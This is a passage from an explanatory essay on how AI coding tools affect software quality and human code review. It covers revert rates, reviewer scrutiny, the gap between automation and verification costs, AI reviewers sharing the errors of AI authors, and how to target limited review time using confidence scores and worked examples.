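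### What a flat revert rate can and cannot show

Reverts did not become more common as a share of pull requests, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a reviewer who approves everything will also produce one.

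Reverts are more informative because they happen after review. But a faulty change leads to a revert only if reviewers miss the fault, someone notices it later, and that person decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. In this invented example, the revert rate stays at about 1% whether or not review gets worse.

| | Before AI | With AI, review as good as before | With AI, review worse |
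|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty pull requests | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Faults that reviewers stop | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Faults that reach the program | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Share of those that staff revert | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Reverts | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Staff might revert a smaller share of faults because they are too busy to trace them, or because AI has made repairs quick. The revert rate would then not show that the number of faults reaching users had tripled. That number doubles even in the middle column, where review is as good as before.

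A flat revert rate makes it unlikely that AI filled the program with code that failed immediately and obviously, because developers would probably have reverted much more of it. But security holes, rare failures and code that is hard to change later could all increase without affecting the revert rate for months.

The researchers also checked whether AI-labelled changes led to more repairs. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a store of code) in the week after merging their own AI-labelled change than after merging an unlabelled one. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the extra fixes had more to do with developers being busy than with faulty changes. This test misses faults that another person fixed or that took more than a week to appear. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster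 than other work, to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, but the company's data do not show whether the bugs were old or new.

The study found that AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier ones. This figure does not measure how often people had to undo AI's work.

### Do reviewers treat AI-written code differently?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, while the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes.

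Comments became much rarer even on code that showed no sign of AI. Reviewers may have had less time for all code, or some of this code may have been written with AI that the researchers could not detect. Longer changes would also receive fewer comments per line, even if reviewers gave each change as much attention as before.

Changes by outsiders may get especially little scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. About two thirds came from contributors with no ownership of the code they changed, and these merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. When people worked without AI, outsiders' changes took longer to merge. Perhaps the AI-assisted changes were simpler, but polished code may also make a stranger look more competent than they are.

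*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, found that pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments, on average, than those from people. All five agents' pull requests also merged faster, possibly because the agents had narrower tasks. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. A comment can point out a fault or ask what the code does, so the number of comments does not measure how many faults reviewers catch.

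It is also unclear whether AI-written code contains more defects. Popescu and colleagues found that developers rewrite agents' code more often, but in a controlled experiment, Borg and colleagues found no penalty when other developers later had to extend code written with AI (both cited in He et al.). *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no robust increase in bug reports and fixes after open-source projects adopted AI. But average monthly commits in those projects also fell from 19.2 to 7.7, so fewer people may have been looking for bugs.

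A better test would have people and AI do the same tasks, give reviewers no hints about who wrote what, and have independent experts count the faults before and after review. This would show what share of the faults reviewers catch in human-written and AI-written code. It would also show how often reviewers reject sound code, which none of these measures captures.

### More code than finished software

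Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and reviewing code. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But projects increased by only 50%, and releases (versions ready for users) by only 30%.

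The gains from AI shrink at each stage between writing code and releasing it. For agents that work alongside the developer, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. A firm that doubles its pull requests, as the one above did, may therefore deliver far less than twice as much software.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks later in production. Review is an obvious candidate, but people also have to decide what to build, test it and agree that it is ready. If commits rise by 180% and releases by 30%, the average release contains about 2.2 times as many commits. Users may therefore be getting more than a 30% increase in output, and whoever approves a release has about twice as much to check.

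### The gap between making and checking

Economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu expect the same problem across the economy. Their 2026 paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. In their model, the cost of automation falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience, and on how long it takes to learn whether something worked. They call the difference between what AI can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap".

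Ease of checking helps explain which AI products succeeded first. People can judge a chatbot's reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds, but a program that runs a company's payments for a month is much harder to judge. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone", because competition will push firms to automate them anyway.

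Suppose a code change costs £200 to write by hand and £20 to review. With £2,200, a firm gets ten reviewed changes. If AI cuts the cost of writing to £10 and review still costs £20, the same money buys 73 reviewed changes or 220 unreviewed ones. The firm can afford to review everything, but it would need more than seven times as many hours of review, and it cannot quickly hire that many people who understand its code. Skipping review would also triple its output, which is very tempting if the faults are slow to appear or mostly harm someone else.

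The company in He and colleagues' study broadly fits this account. Human review grew with the number of reviewers, not the amount of code, and the company responded by letting more code through without human review. The other half of the claim is harder to check at this company. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. AI was doing much more of the work by the end, so this doesn't show that automation became more expensive, but the savings must have come from developers' time rather than cheaper tools.

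The study also found no clear sign of the harm that the theory predicts. Catalini and colleagues would reply that the harm builds up as "hidden debt" that ordinary measures miss. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since flat revert rates fit both a healthy program and a decaying one. A firm could test for hidden debt by having experts thoroughly examine a random sample of merged changes every few months. If serious faults became more common while the revert rate stayed flat, that would be good evidence for it.

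Catalini and colleagues share Bainbridge's worry that future supervisors will never have learned the job by doing it. Code review teaches developers how a program works, so they may learn less when a reviewer approves code without comment, even if the code is fine. In a study by He and colleagues, output increased similarly among junior and senior engineers, but this doesn't show whether the juniors were learning to review.

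### Machines that check machines

An obvious reply to Catalini and colleagues is that people need not do all the checking. Software firms have long used automated tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected result. Rerunning a test costs almost nothing. AI reviewers can also read every change within minutes, and at the company described above they soon reviewed more of the code than people did.

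Checks done by AI can share the mistakes of the AI that wrote the code. If an AI misunderstands a request and then writes both the code and its tests, the code may pass because the tests contain the same misunderstanding. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason. Li and Hai's finding that language models share many of their errors gives this argument some support.

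Suppose an AI writes 1,000 changes, of which 60 contain careless slips and 40 rest on a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted. An AI reviewer catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misunderstandings, while a person catches half of each.

| Who reviews | Slips left | Misunderstandings left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| AI | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| AI twice, making the same errors | 6 | 36 | 42 |
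| AI, then person | 3 | 18 | 21 |

A firm that compared the totals would correctly conclude that the AI was the better reviewer, and might remove the person, who would have caught half the faults the AI left. The person would find only about one fault in every 48 changes, which makes it harder to stay alert, as it is for people who supervise other machines that rarely fail. The firm might do better to have the AI look for slips and ask the person only whether the change does what the customer wanted.

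A separate AI reviewer may still help, because agents often ignore evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The researchers judged that an independent reviewer reading this evidence could have caught most of the errors.

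They did not test such a reviewer, and an AI did the analysis. The study also included only failures, so it could not measure how often the reviewer would object to a run that was going well. False alarms matter in code review too, because someone has to read them. Review bots wrote about half of all comments at He and colleagues' company.

### Why equally accurate systems need different amounts of review

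If people can check only some of an AI's work, it helps to know which parts are likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using medical records instead of code. The study gave 16 AI systems 750 questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and assumed a clinician would review the rest.

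GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used to set the thresholds, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To show with statistical confidence that at least 76% of final verdicts would be right, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = ca + (1 − c)h

where c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those verdicts, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. Two systems can have the same overall accuracy but different values of a, because a depends on whether the errors fall among the low-confidence cases. Among the half of cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. If we pick one right and one wrong verdict at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4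 (counting ties as half). A useless confidence score would manage 50%.

The formula also shows how much human review a good confidence score could avoid. The researchers aimed for 81% accuracy on the first half of the cases, to leave a margin for bad luck on the second half, and assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right. To reach that target, people would have had to review about 49% of cases if Sonnet 5's confidence had been useless, and about 9% if it had identified every error. Both systems fall between these extremes, and Sonnet 5 is closer to the better one.

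The assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time is generous, because they receive the cases that the AI found hardest. Chatrath and colleagues calculated that, to meet the target, reviewers would have to be right 68% of the time in Sonnet 5's arrangement and about 81% of the time in GPT-5.4's.

The exact share of cases that people must review also depends on how finely a system grades its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and no threshold met the researchers' target without sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus's confidence scores separated its errors from its correct answers better than those of the equally accurate MiniMax M3. Yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold made it much more reliable than the target required. Coarse grading does not explain Sonnet 5's advantage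 over GPT-5.4, since Sonnet 5 needed less review and still ended up more reliable.

A firm choosing an AI coding tool should therefore consider both how many errors the tool makes and how well the firm can predict them. The ranking might be different for code, but the firm can test this by recording each change's confidence score and checking a sample of changes for faults.

### Spending a fixed amount of review time

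A firm with a fixed number of reviewing hours should first review the changes where a minute of attention prevents the most harm, which are not always the changes most likely to contain errors. If we ignore wrongly blocked changes, the harm prevented per minute is the chance of a fault times the detection rate times the harm the fault would cause, divided by the minutes needed for review. In this invented example, reviewers catch 60% of faults.

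| Type of change | Number per day | Chance of a fault | Harm from a fault | Review time | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment system | 20 | 5% | £10,000 | 30 minutes | £10 |
| Ordinary feature | 100 | 10% | £500 | 15 minutes | £2 |
| Internal tool | 80 | 15% | £50 | 10 minutes | £0.45 |

With ten hours of review a day, the firm can examine every payment change and prevent an average of £6,000 of harm. If it reviewed the same fraction of each type of change, it would prevent about £1,900. The internal tools have the most faults but are the least worth checking. Extra hours would go to ordinary features, where an hour of review prevents much less harm. The simulations in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* also show diminishing returns to additional review.

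A firm can set such priorities even if its AI gives no useful confidence score. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes sending a step to a person if the situation has rarely occurred before, if past staff chose many different next steps in it, or if a lot of money is involved. In records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company, 1.7% of next steps had too little history behind them if 50 past examples count as enough, and 12.5% did if the threshold is 1,000. Pal and Bhattacharya counted their simulated agent as correct when it did what staff had done, so the method would reproduce any habitual mistakes. For code, a firm might flag changes to files that developers rarely touch.

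The firm also has to estimate how often each type of change is faulty, which requires people to examine samples. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a fixed budget for such checks. The best number of checks for each category is proportional to

√(wA/c)

where w is the importance of the category, c is the cost of a check, and A is how much human answers still vary after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If payment code is 16 times as important as other code, takes four times as long to check and is otherwise similar, the firm should sample twice as many payment changes. This rule aims at accurate estimates for whole categories, so it complements the ranking above, which aims at catching individual faults.

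Because A is unknown at first, Ye and colleagues designed a method that learns it during checking. In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of equal sampling with up to 22.7% fewer human answers, but in a real survey with 68 questions the reduction was at most 4.5%. The gains were larger when importance, cost and difficulty all varied widely, as they probably do between a payment system and an internal tool.
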